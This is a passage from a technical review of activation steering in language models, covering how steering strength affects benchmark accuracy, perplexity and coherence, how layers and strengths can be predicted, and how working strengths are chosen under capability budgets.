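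MMLU accuracy still depends on the steering method and its strength. When Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy stayed roughly level only for steering factors between −5 and 5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One method lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points when used for honesty, while another stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score. The first method uses a boundary meant to separate honest from dishonest activations. Neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of it, so harmless inputs received too much steering. MMLU accuracy can therefore fall sharply when steering alters how a model processes the question, which is another reason not to treat Izawa and colleagues' flat scores as typical.

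Neither Izawa et al. nor Sprejer et al. scored the same steered model on both short answers and written reasoning, which would directly test the answer-length explanation.

### Written answers at settings that pass short tests

Raj comes closest to that test. He chose strengths that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within a 3-point limit, then measured how the same settings affected performance on other tasks across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. One of these tasks was GSM8K, in which the model sees eight worked examples and then writes out its own solutions.

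GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The comparison favours the three multiple-choice tests because Raj chose settings that did well on them, and GSM8K also requires different skills. Even so, it shows that settings that cause only a small loss on short tests can cause a larger one on longer written work.

Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall when considered individually. The test had only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points. If steering changed the result on one question in five, a 10-point fall would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so accuracy may also have fallen in the other 42 combinations. If steering had no effect, only one or two combinations would be expected to show a clear fall by chance, so 14 is strong evidence that at least some of the losses are real. Because every combination used the same 64 questions, the average is less precise than it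 would be from 56 separate experiments.

Raj also had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. When a response reached the limit of 2,056 tokens, he ran it again with a limit of 4,096, and some still didn't stop. All of these came from Llama 3.1. Steering it away from refusal caused 7 of 24 answers to run on, and steering it towards hallucination caused 5 of 24. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this failure, because it doesn't require the model to end its own answer.

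A judge then scored the remaining answers for the target behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy steering worked as intended, with average scores of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering, but also fell slightly, to 2.51, under positive steering. Before judging, Raj removed every prompt with a non-ending answer, along with its matching answers from the other two conditions. This kept the comparisons fair, but the scores leave out the most obvious breakdowns, even though more than a quarter of Llama 3.1's answers under negative refusal steering were unusable.

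### Perplexity depends on whose text it scores

Two studies show that output perplexity can miss repetitive text. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), steering Qwen3 1.7B towards formality at α = 0.6 produced an answer that kept repeating "singular" and "singularly", yet its perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text. Scoring with an independent model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave almost the same ratio, 1.13, so the low ratio was not caused by Qwen scoring its own writing. The paper discards text as destroyed when perplexity rises tenfold, a rule that would not catch this repetition. At strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, perplexity fell to 0.90 and 0.84 times its unsteered value.

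Small models steered towards emotions in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down in two ways. Some produced incoherent text with words from other languages, and perplexity rose, while others repeated words such as "contentment", and perplexity fell. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 60.5 at a strength of 0.005 to 19.6 at 0.05. It also fell in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model whose text stayed coherent, to 0.9 times its value at the weaker strength. A fall in output perplexity can therefore accompany either coherent text or a collapse into repetition. For a similar reason, *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports perplexity together with a score from a classifier trained to sort text by quality.

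If a sweep includes both of these kinds of breakdown, rises and falls in perplexity can cancel out in the average. This may partly explain why output perplexity matched coherence poorly in Izawa and colleagues' results, although they do not report how often the text became repetitive.

Raj measured perplexity on human-written text, so repetitive model output could not lower the score. The test used 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model, at the settings that had passed the multiple-choice tests. Perplexity rose by 6.63 per cent on average, or about 0.064 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms.) This rise makes a 20-token sentence about 3.6 times less likely under the steered model.

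Across all 56 combinations, the rise in perplexity also had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength η, compared with 0.57 for the loss of accuracy on GSM8K. Part of the difference probably comes from test size, since an average over thousands of tokens is much less noisy than one over 64 problems. But a strong correlation with η doesn't establish that perplexity predicts coherence, and Raj did not collect coherence scores.

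Perplexity on human-written text can rise sharply at higher strengths. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured it while subtracting deception vectors at layers 19 to 32. For one vector taken from the last token of the prompt, perplexity was 5.2 at a strength of −0.5, 7.3 at −1 and 13.9 at −1.5. For the matching vector taken from response tokens, it was 8.0, 48 and 276 at the same strengths. Random vectors left perplexity close to normal. The response-token vectors also steered less effectively than the prompt-token vectors.

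### Which measures give early warning

Perplexity on human-written text is the most promising measure for finding where capability loss begins. It requires no judge, and a large sample of text makes small changes visible. It is less useful for finding where answers become unusable, because no single rise in perplexity marks that point across models and vectors. Finding that point requires generated text of the length users will see.

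| Measure | What it can do as text breaks down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human-written text | Rise from low strengths onwards | Doesn't show when answers become unusable |
| Coherence of written answers | Fall before MMLU and IFEval | Can penalise an intended change of style |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | Fall sharply | Can confuse missing answers with lost knowledge |
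| Share of answers that never end | Rise while short tests still pass | Misses nonsense that ends normally |
| IFEval | Fall late | Partly checks form rather than sense |
| Output perplexity | Rise, fall or stay level | Repetition lowers it |
| Accuracy on short answers | Stay almost level | Involves very little generated text |

Accuracy, perplexity and coherence don't fail in a fixed order. An "educational" Auto Steer setting lowered accuracy and coherence together, while hallucination steering can affect answers to factual questions before the writing looks damaged.

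A flat MMLU curve is therefore weak evidence of how well a steered model writes. In Sauter and Schirmer's sweep, where MMLU stayed nearly flat, the model may have written well at both ends of the range or become incoherent long before reaching them.

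## Can the loss be predicted from the layer, the model or the vector?

Researchers can only partly predict the loss. Sweeps have similar overall shapes in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and simple measurements on the unsteered model can identify layers where steering works well. These measurements don't give the strength at which the curve bends, and the range of useful coefficients can differ more than twentyfold between models. Calculating the loss at a particular strength without running the sweep is even harder, because the quadratic law covers only weak steering and the constants in Xu and colleagues' curves come from the sweep itself.

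### The shape carries over, but the scale does not

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers with Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They steered towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths. A judge model labelled an answer under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer was incoherent, and successful if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. In all three models, stronger steering steadily reduced the share of under-steered answers and increased the share of over-steered ones, while the success rate rose and then fell.

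This shape follows partly from the labels, because an incoherent answer cannot count as a success. The averages also hide large differences between concepts. Some went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others had a wide useful range. The choice of prompt made less difference than the choice of concept.

The scale of the coefficients varied much more. Fan and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors and the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognise the concept. The classifier vectors needed coefficients over 20 times smaller in Llama than in Qwen and Gemma, where they needed coefficients about 20 times larger than the difference-of-means vectors did. These are raw coefficients, so differences in the lengths of the vectors and residual streams may explain much of the gap. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, also found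 that the breakdown strength depended on the architecture. It warns against using the same strength in another model without checking the generated text.

The type of behaviour is not a reliable guide either. In Bas and Novak's sweep, style and format traits reached some of the highest peaks. In Fan and colleagues' data, difference-of-means steering succeeded in only 9 to 12 per cent of answers when the target was a surface feature such as emojis, compared with about 20 to 30 per cent for more abstract concepts. The scoring rules may explain the disagreement. A judge can recognise capital letters even in nonsense, but Fan and colleagues did not count nonsense as a success.

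### Finding a good layer

Raj's best layers were deeper in Qwen2.5 than in the other three models, but within each model the best layers for the seven behaviours were close together. In Llama 2, they were layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five. The best layer for one behaviour is therefore a good starting point for another in the same model. However, Raj chose layers by their steering effect alone and measured capability afterwards. Steering at a nearby layer might have had a slightly weaker effect and caused much less capability loss.

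*Sweep Less, Steer More* replaces most of the layer search with a calculation. It uses the discriminability index, d′, which measures how cleanly the steering vector separates the examples used to build it. The calculation places each example on the line through the two means, with the negative mean at −1 and the positive mean at +1. The means are always 2 apart on this scale, so

d′ = 2 / s

where s is the typical spread of the examples around their own mean. If s is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. If s is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The activations are already available from building the vector, so the calculation costs almost nothing.

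The study tested five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search covered 110 settings (22 layers at five strengths each). Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ reduced this to 15 settings and achieved a median of 97 per cent of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions. Using only the top layer achieved 83 per cent. For written answers, the top layer achieved 89 per cent with vectors averaged over all the tokens of the example responses, but 33 per cent with vectors built from the last token.

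A high d′ does not indicate how strongly to steer, so the study still had to try coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each layer. For written answers, it also used a fluency check to discard strengths that garbled the text.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the most likely token at that layer is already the correct answer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this share was zero up to layer 15 on tasks such as naming the country whose capital is Paris, and it peaked between layers 23 and 25. Steering on these tasks had no effect at the middle layer but worked at late layers.

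These layers are much later than Raj's, probably because the tasks differ. Billa steered towards a single word, which the output matrix can produce directly. Sycophantic answers use different words for each prompt, so the later layers must do more computation after the vector is added.

Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the predictor's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in the target word's probability. Values from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted which concepts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could be steered towards, with a correlation of 0.85. The ranking of concepts therefore transfers between models better than the coefficients do.

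Billa also measured side effects as the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, and divided the target effect by this divergence to get an efficiency score. For arithmetic, efficiency was 0.84 at the recommended layer and 0.094 at the middle layer. The predictor's peak value correlated with efficiency at 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. But the predictor already tracks the target effect, and a larger effect can raise efficiency even if the side effects are no smaller. Efficiency also depends on the steering strength α. When steering is weak, the effect grows in proportion to α and the divergence in proportion to α², so halving α roughly doubles efficiency.

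### How well relative strength predicts the loss

Once the layer is fixed, relative strength η is an obvious candidate for predicting the loss. Raj's overall rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the rise in cross-entropy on Wikipedia text hides differences between the four models, with 14 settings each:

| Model | Rank correlation with η | Linear correlation with η |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.56 | 0.71 |
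| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All four together | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The linear correlation between η and the loss is lower for the four models together than for any one of them. This would happen if the loss rose with η at a different rate in each model. A larger η generally means a larger loss, but a formula that predicts the loss from η in Llama 3.1 would probably be wrong for Qwen2.5, so users still have to choose a strength for each model separately.

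With only 14 settings, a rank correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.84. Raj had also chosen the settings to keep losses small on three multiple-choice tests, so they provide little evidence about how η relates to loss once a model starts to break down.

The most vulnerable capability also depended on the model. The test that limited how strongly Raj could steer was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three models.

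η also uses one average length for the residual stream at each layer, which may be a weakness. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured this length at the last token of each of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation was between 1.7 and 8 per cent of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 14.6 per cent across all eight models tested. If η is 0.20 at the average length, it is 0.22 for a token whose stream is 8 per cent shorter. The average is therefore a reasonable summary for most of these models, although it doesn't capture another source of variation.

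### One coefficient changes both direction and length

Adding a vector changes the direction of the residual stream and also its length. Suppose the stream has length r and the steering vector has length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After steering,

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

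new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

Here are three tokens with r = 100 and α = 50, so that η is 0.5 for each:

| Starting cosine | New length | New cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 97 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 112 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 124 | 0.64 |

The same coefficient shortens one stream slightly and lengthens another by about a quarter. The two streams also end up at quite different angles to the vector, so neither α nor η fully describes how steering affects a token.

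Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing.

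They then steered every token to a chosen cosine with the vector in two ways. One added enough of the vector to reach that cosine, which usually lengthened the stream. The other rotated the stream and kept its original length. Both gave the same final direction, but at high cosines rotation increased perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than addition did, and also lowered MMLU accuracy more. For a token that starts at right angles to the vector, addition makes the stream 15 per cent longer at a cosine of 0.5 and 40 per cent longer at 0.7.

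They tested the effect of length alone by keeping the cosine at 0.7 and making the rotated stream 20 per cent longer. This cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They didn't try an increase above 20 per cent, so the best length may be greater.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated stream has too little room for information about the context. At a cosine of 0.7, rotation shrinks the part of the stream at right angles to the vector to 71 per cent of its original length, whereas addition leaves it unchanged. But the next layer normalises the stream first, so its output is the same in both cases. The difference must arise when the layers add their output back to the stream, because the same output changes the direction of a short stream more than a long one. Nobody has shown why this affects perplexity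 so much.

Length mattered much less in ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient, where rescaling each stream to its original length after adding the vector made little difference. The loss may therefore depend on how steering is spread across tokens as well as on its average size. Stream lengths varied much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a fixed coefficient steers Gemma less evenly. This could be one reason models respond differently at the same η, but the experiments did not test it. They also steered only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

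### What the training examples reveal

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across their 50 behaviours between the average trait score after steering and the separation between the positive and negative examples. With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24, so this result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The paper describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the examples, so it is unclear which one the correlation uses.

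Other studies measure separation as the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them, and this does predict steering success. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this measure, d′, to 36 multiple-choice behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector came from 250 examples and was tested on 500 others. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer and gave more reliable results. The average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples also predicted success. This average is high when the differences all point in nearly the same direction.

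Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to make these behaviours easier to steer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 data sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

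S = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

where |μ| is the length of the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. They measured steerability as the slope of a line showing how the preference for the target answer changes with the coefficient. S correlated with this slope at 0.76 overall, and at 0.74 after they controlled for either the layer or the data set.

Vector length may explain part of this correlation. A longer vector moves the model further for each unit of α, which makes the slope steeper, and the same length appears in the numerator of S. Length cannot explain all of it, because the average cosine does not depend on length and still correlated with the slope at 0.63 to 0.82 in each model.

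Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether separation predicts capability loss. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that better separation could make a model easier to steer and still harm its fluency. Their results don't directly contradict Bas and Novak's, because Bas and Novak used written answers and a different measure of separation.

The signal-to-noise ratio also suggests why Bas and Novak's vegan vectors broke down at higher coefficients when they came from more examples. If the examples are independent, and S is the ratio for the true, noise-free vector, then with n examples on each side

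average squared length of the measured vector = |μ|² × (1 + 1/(nS))

The extra term is noise. For S = 0.1, it shrinks as follows:

| Examples on each side | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the noise-free vector | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Share of squared length due to noise | 50% | 9% | 1% |

With ten examples, half of the measured vector's squared length is unrelated to the trait but still shifts the activations. In an artificial data set where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the measured vector matched it.

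The formula also suggests that the breakdown point shifts partly because the coefficient multiplies vectors of different lengths. In this example, multiplying the ten-example vector by 5 gives the same length as multiplying the noise-free one by 7. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that the raw difference between the two groups shrank as they added examples. Plotting their curves against η would show how much of the apparent robustness remains.

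### Predicting the strength a feature needs

*Look Before You Steer* tries to predict the steering strength required for single features of a sparse autoencoder. Its main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours, which can be calculated from the autoencoder's weights alone. To measure the required strength, the study steered each feature at coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

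Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed less steering, which gives the negative correlations below. The correlations exclude features that never reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | Depth | Rank correlation | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.55 | 3% |
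| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.22 | 0% |

Steering one feature also pushes the model along the directions of similar features, or neighbours, so neighbours linked to refusal can add to the effect. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

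The method can rank features but cannot predict the coefficient each one needs. Given one random feature that needed a coefficient of 3 or less and one that did not, it ranked the pair correctly 61 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A regression to predict the coefficient itself had an R² between −0.01 and 0.07 in four of the five Gemma tests and −0.70 in the fifth, at layer 36 of the larger model. The coarse grid of coefficients probably made the coefficient harder to predict. The pattern partly reversed in Qwen3 8B, where features in crowded neighbourhoods were less likely to reach the threshold, and density did not predict the coefficient among those that did.

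In the table, fewer features failed at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model than at layer 20 of the smaller one. This difference could reflect size or depth, because layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model and three quarters of the way through the smaller one. Llama 70B's smaller losses under Auto Steer are better evidence that larger models are easier to steer, although they come from a single default setting.

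*Look Before You Steer* did not measure side effects. A feature that is easy to steer because it moves its neighbours could also cause more unintended changes. A low required coefficient would then be a poor sign of safety.

### Predicting breakdown from the first few tokens

Breakdown is easier to predict once the steered model has begun its answer. Fan and colleagues generated up to six tokens with steering, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the two models' residual streams at several layers. They trained a classifier on these comparisons to predict whether the full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

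With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 out of 1 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. It recognised over-steering most easily, identifying 87 to 93 per cent of cases correctly, but mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successful answers for under-steered ones. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information. The direction in which steering had moved the stream mattered more than the distance, which fits the finding that η alone only partly predicts the outcome.

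Fan and colleagues used these predictions to rank the candidate strengths for each prompt, then generated full answers at up to 20 of those strengths. This method found a successful strength about 98 per cent as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. But the classifier must be trained on a large set of labelled answers, and it still needs a few steered tokens at every candidate strength. It also predicts whether an answer will be coherent, not how much accuracy the model will lose on other tasks. The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

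## How is a working strength chosen, and does the choice hold on new data?

A common way to choose a working strength is to set a capability budget, the largest capability loss the user will accept, and pick the strength with the largest target effect within that budget. In Raj's tests on four models, settings chosen this way had almost the same target effect on new questions, but the limits on capability loss held less reliably. With a budget of 1 percentage point, most settings failed his check on new questions, although much of that may be statistical noise rather than damage.

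### Choosing a strength and freezing it

Trying many strengths and reporting the best score on the same questions tends to overstate that score, because it is partly due to chance. To avoid this, Raj split the data. For sycophancy, he used 900 questions to build the vector, 300 others to choose the layer and strength, and 300 more for a final test. For corrigibility, the smallest set, the split was 204, 68 and 68. He also split MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag into a selection part and a held-out part, with between 1,172 and 1,500 questions in each.

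He first picks the layer on behaviour alone, by adding the best gain in the positive direction to the best gain in the negative direction. At that layer, he measures how each strength changes accuracy on the three benchmarks. He resamples the questions 10,000 times to get a 95 per cent confidence interval for each change, and takes the lowest of the three lower ends as the capability margin C(α). A strength is allowed if

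C(α) ≥ −ε

where ε is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. From the allowed strengths, he takes the one with the largest behavioural gain. Zero is always allowed, so a model that he cannot usefully steer within the budget stays unsteered.

Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give gains of 0.04, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.15, with margins of −0.6, −1.8, −2.7 and −5.4 points. With a 1-point budget, the chosen strength is 0.5. With a budget of either 3 or 5 points, it is 1.5, because the margin of −5.4 points at strength 2 exceeds both budgets.

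Raj then freezes the setting and runs the final test. The setting passes if the interval for the behavioural gain lies entirely above zero and all three benchmarks again stay within the budget. A failure never leads to a new choice. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 choices at each budget:

| Budget | Chose zero | Chose a non-zero strength | Passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
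| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The percentages exclude cases where the chosen strength was zero. With those included, a 1-point budget produced a confirmed setting in 16 per cent of the 56 combinations, and a 3-point budget did so in 71 per cent.

The change in behaviour was the more stable of the two results. The 109 distinct non-zero settings that were chosen had an average gain of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, and the typical difference for a single setting was 0.019. Luck could inflate the selected gains only slightly, because there were only four non-zero strengths to choose from in each direction. Someone who picked the best of several hundred settings should expect a larger drop on held-out questions.

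Capability was less stable than the behavioural gain. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still had a clear behavioural gain, but only 9 stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 48 of 55 kept their gain and 44 stayed within the budget. The differences between models are hard to interpret with so few cases. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings passed and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, however, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, with 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14.

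### Why a 1-point budget is hard to certify

A setting can fail the 1-point test without doing any damage. Suppose that steering changes the result on 4 per cent of 1,500 questions, turning 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Accuracy is exactly the same as before. But the lower end of the confidence interval is approximately

d − 1.96 √((f − d²) / n)

where d is the measured change in accuracy, f is the share of questions whose result flips and n is the number of questions. With d = 0, f = 0.04 and n = 1,500, this comes to −1.0 point (−1.01 before rounding), so the setting narrowly fails.

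The number of flips and the size of the test both matter. The table gives the lower end of the interval, in percentage points, when equal numbers of answers flip each way:

| Share of answers that flip | 1,500 questions | 7,021 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4% | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −1.6 | −0.7 |

The larger number of questions is half of the full MMLU test. *LocUS* (2026), a study of which parts of a model to steer, uses one half of MMLU to screen candidate strengths and reports results on the other half. With that many questions, all three harmless settings in the table would meet a 1-point budget.

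The measured change also varies by chance. A harmless setting that flips 4 per cent of answers would pass all three of Raj's held-out benchmarks only about 10 per cent of the time at a 1-point budget, but almost always at 3 points. If it flipped 2 per cent, it would pass about 41 per cent of the time at 1 point. (These figures assume the three benchmarks are independent.) The observed pass rate of 38 per cent could therefore have arisen even if none of the 24 settings reduced accuracy. Raj cautions that the low pass rate may partly reflect conservative confidence bounds.

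Failing the test at 1 point means only that the test could not rule out a larger loss. Showing that accuracy fell by more than 1 point would require the whole interval to lie below −1.

The failures at 3 points are better evidence of damage. Eleven of the 55 settings exceeded that budget on the held-out benchmarks, and noise alone would rarely cause this unless steering flipped far more answers than in these examples. The true losses may still have been no more than 3 points. If a setting lowers the score by 2 points and flips 4 per cent of answers, the lower end of its interval is about −3, so it passes each benchmark roughly half the time. Raj's method tends to select such borderline settings because it takes the strongest effect the budget allows.

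A more lenient rule would reject a strength only when the data prove a loss. With too few questions, that rule accepts harmful settings, whereas Raj's rule rejects harmless ones. Raj's rule is therefore safer for the benchmarks it covers, but it does not protect other tasks, such as GSM8K.

### New questions from a different source

The close match between 0.125 and 0.124 applies to new questions of the same kind. Raj also ran a harder test with the sycophancy data, which include questions about natural language processing research and politics. He rebuilt the vector from one subject and tested it on the other, keeping the layer and strength he had already chosen.

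Of the 16 combinations of model, subject and direction, 14 moved the answers the intended way, and 9 did so clearly. Nine combinations had shown a clear gain on the subject that supplied the vector, and the median one kept 46.5 per cent of that gain on the other subject, though the range was wide. In Llama 3.1, a vector built from research questions reduced sycophancy by 0.264 on research questions and by 0.070 on political ones. In Mistral, the research vector reduced sycophancy by 0.037 on research questions but increased it by 0.026 on political ones. Some gains were larger on the other subject. Llama 3.1's political vector reduced sycophancy by 0.032 on political questions and by 0.085 on research questions.

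Hallucination steering transferred more consistently. On 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the original settings, kept unchanged, worked clearly in 7 of 8 cases, with gains between 0.035 and 0.092. Neither experiment remeasured capability, so the results show only whether the chosen settings still steer behaviour on a new subject.

### Limiting the change in predictions

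Calculating how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, and capping that movement, is faster than running benchmarks at every strength. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used such a cap to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. They built each vector from 50 problems, using a wordy solution by the model itself and a concise one by GPT-4o for each problem.

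They limit the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions to ε = 0.001. (This ε is a divergence, whereas Raj's is a loss of accuracy.) The divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. If each unit of strength moves the logits by a distance a, then

¼a²α² ≤ ε, which gives α ≤ 2√ε / a

For a = 0.2, the cap is about 0.32. The full formula lowers the cap further when the logits do not change in proportion to α. Azizi and colleagues estimate both quantities from 50 activations, which takes a few seconds and needs no generated text.

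They tested the resulting strengths on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Model | Strength | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.275 | 88.8, 89.0 | 3,984, 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.46 | 89.2, 89.2 | 3,554, 2,353 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.50 | 93.8, 94.2 | 4,508, 2,222 |

The small gains in accuracy are well within the noise of a 500-question test, but the answers became much shorter. Vectors also transferred between problem sets. With a vector from GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.8 per cent on MATH500 with 1,631 tokens.

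Azizi and colleagues then swept the strength from 0 to 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model. As the strength increased, the reasoning at first got shorter with little effect on accuracy. Beyond a certain point, it kept getting shorter but accuracy dropped significantly. The calculated cap of 0.275 was close to that point.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one sweep of one model on one benchmark, and the cap depends on the choice of ε. Because the cap grows with √ε, a limit of 0.004 instead of 0.001 could have raised it to as much as 0.55, beyond the end of the sweep. The derivation does not show that reasoning starts to fail at 0.001. A stronger test would fix ε in advance and compare the cap with the measured bend in many models and tasks.

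The guarantee also does not strictly cover activations where steering has a larger effect, because Azizi and colleagues use the median of their 50 estimates of a. It applies to one token at a time, and over an unsteered answer of about 4,000 tokens the divergence can add up to 4, too much for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything about the whole answer. Steering that shortens an answer by more than half must change the whole answer a great deal. The cap therefore keeps individual predictions close to normal, but it does not ensure that the final answer is correct or distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

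### Limiting perplexity

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, set a working range instead of a single strength so that users could freely adjust traits such as extraversion without breaking the model. The bottom of the range is the weakest strength that produces a statistically significant change in the trait. The top is the strength that has the greatest effect while raising perplexity by less than 50 per cent and lowering F1 by less than 25 per cent. F1 usually measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

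In Llama 3 8B, they raised extraversion and neuroticism and lowered agreeableness at the same time. To reduce interference, they trained each vector on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted. On a scale of 1 to 5, extraversion rose from 3.5 to 4.2, neuroticism rose from 2.9 to 4.1 and agreeableness fell from 4.0 to 2.6. Perplexity rose by 46 per cent, from 9.95 to 14.54, and F1 fell by 23 per cent, both just inside their limits. Scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA did not change.

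A 50 per cent limit on the rise in perplexity is generous, because a rise that large makes a typical 20-token sentence about 3,300 times less likely, compared with about 3.6 times at Raj's 3-point settings. The F1 limit adds little protection, because the unsteered score was only 0.065 and a drop to 0.050 is hard to interpret. Hoppe and colleagues also capped generated answers at 20 tokens, too few to show whether longer answers would drift or fail to end.

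The strengths were tuned and the results measured with the same kind of personality questionnaire, so the reported trait scores do not show how well the chosen strengths hold in ordinary conversation. The safe strength for each trait also shrank as more traits were combined, so a range set for extraversion alone may be too wide once neuroticism is added.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search that would reduce the number of strengths to test. The first step finds the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, when probability concentrates on a few tokens or predictions barely depend on the prompt. The second step searches below that strength for the one that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a limit.

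The first step could take very little compute, since it needs only next-token probabilities on a few prompts. But text usually becomes unusable well before predictions stop depending on the prompt, so the choice depends mostly on the second step. In their theory, the probability of the concept keeps rising with strength, so the best choice is always the strongest one the user's limit allows. At strengths near zero, where cross-entropy grows with α², doubling the limit raises the permitted strength by only about 41 per cent. They suggest this procedure in their conclusion and do not report a test of it.

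The goal of steering is sometimes to match a target rather than to maximize an effect. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model's answers towards the values of a particular country, as measured by the World Values Survey. It caps the range of strengths at the point where perplexity worsens and further steering has little effect. Within that range, it picks the strength that brings the model closest to the survey results, using 120 examples kept apart from the final test. The strength that best matches the target can be well within the cap, and steering harder would make the match worse even if it did no damage to the model.

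### Can one strength suit every prompt?

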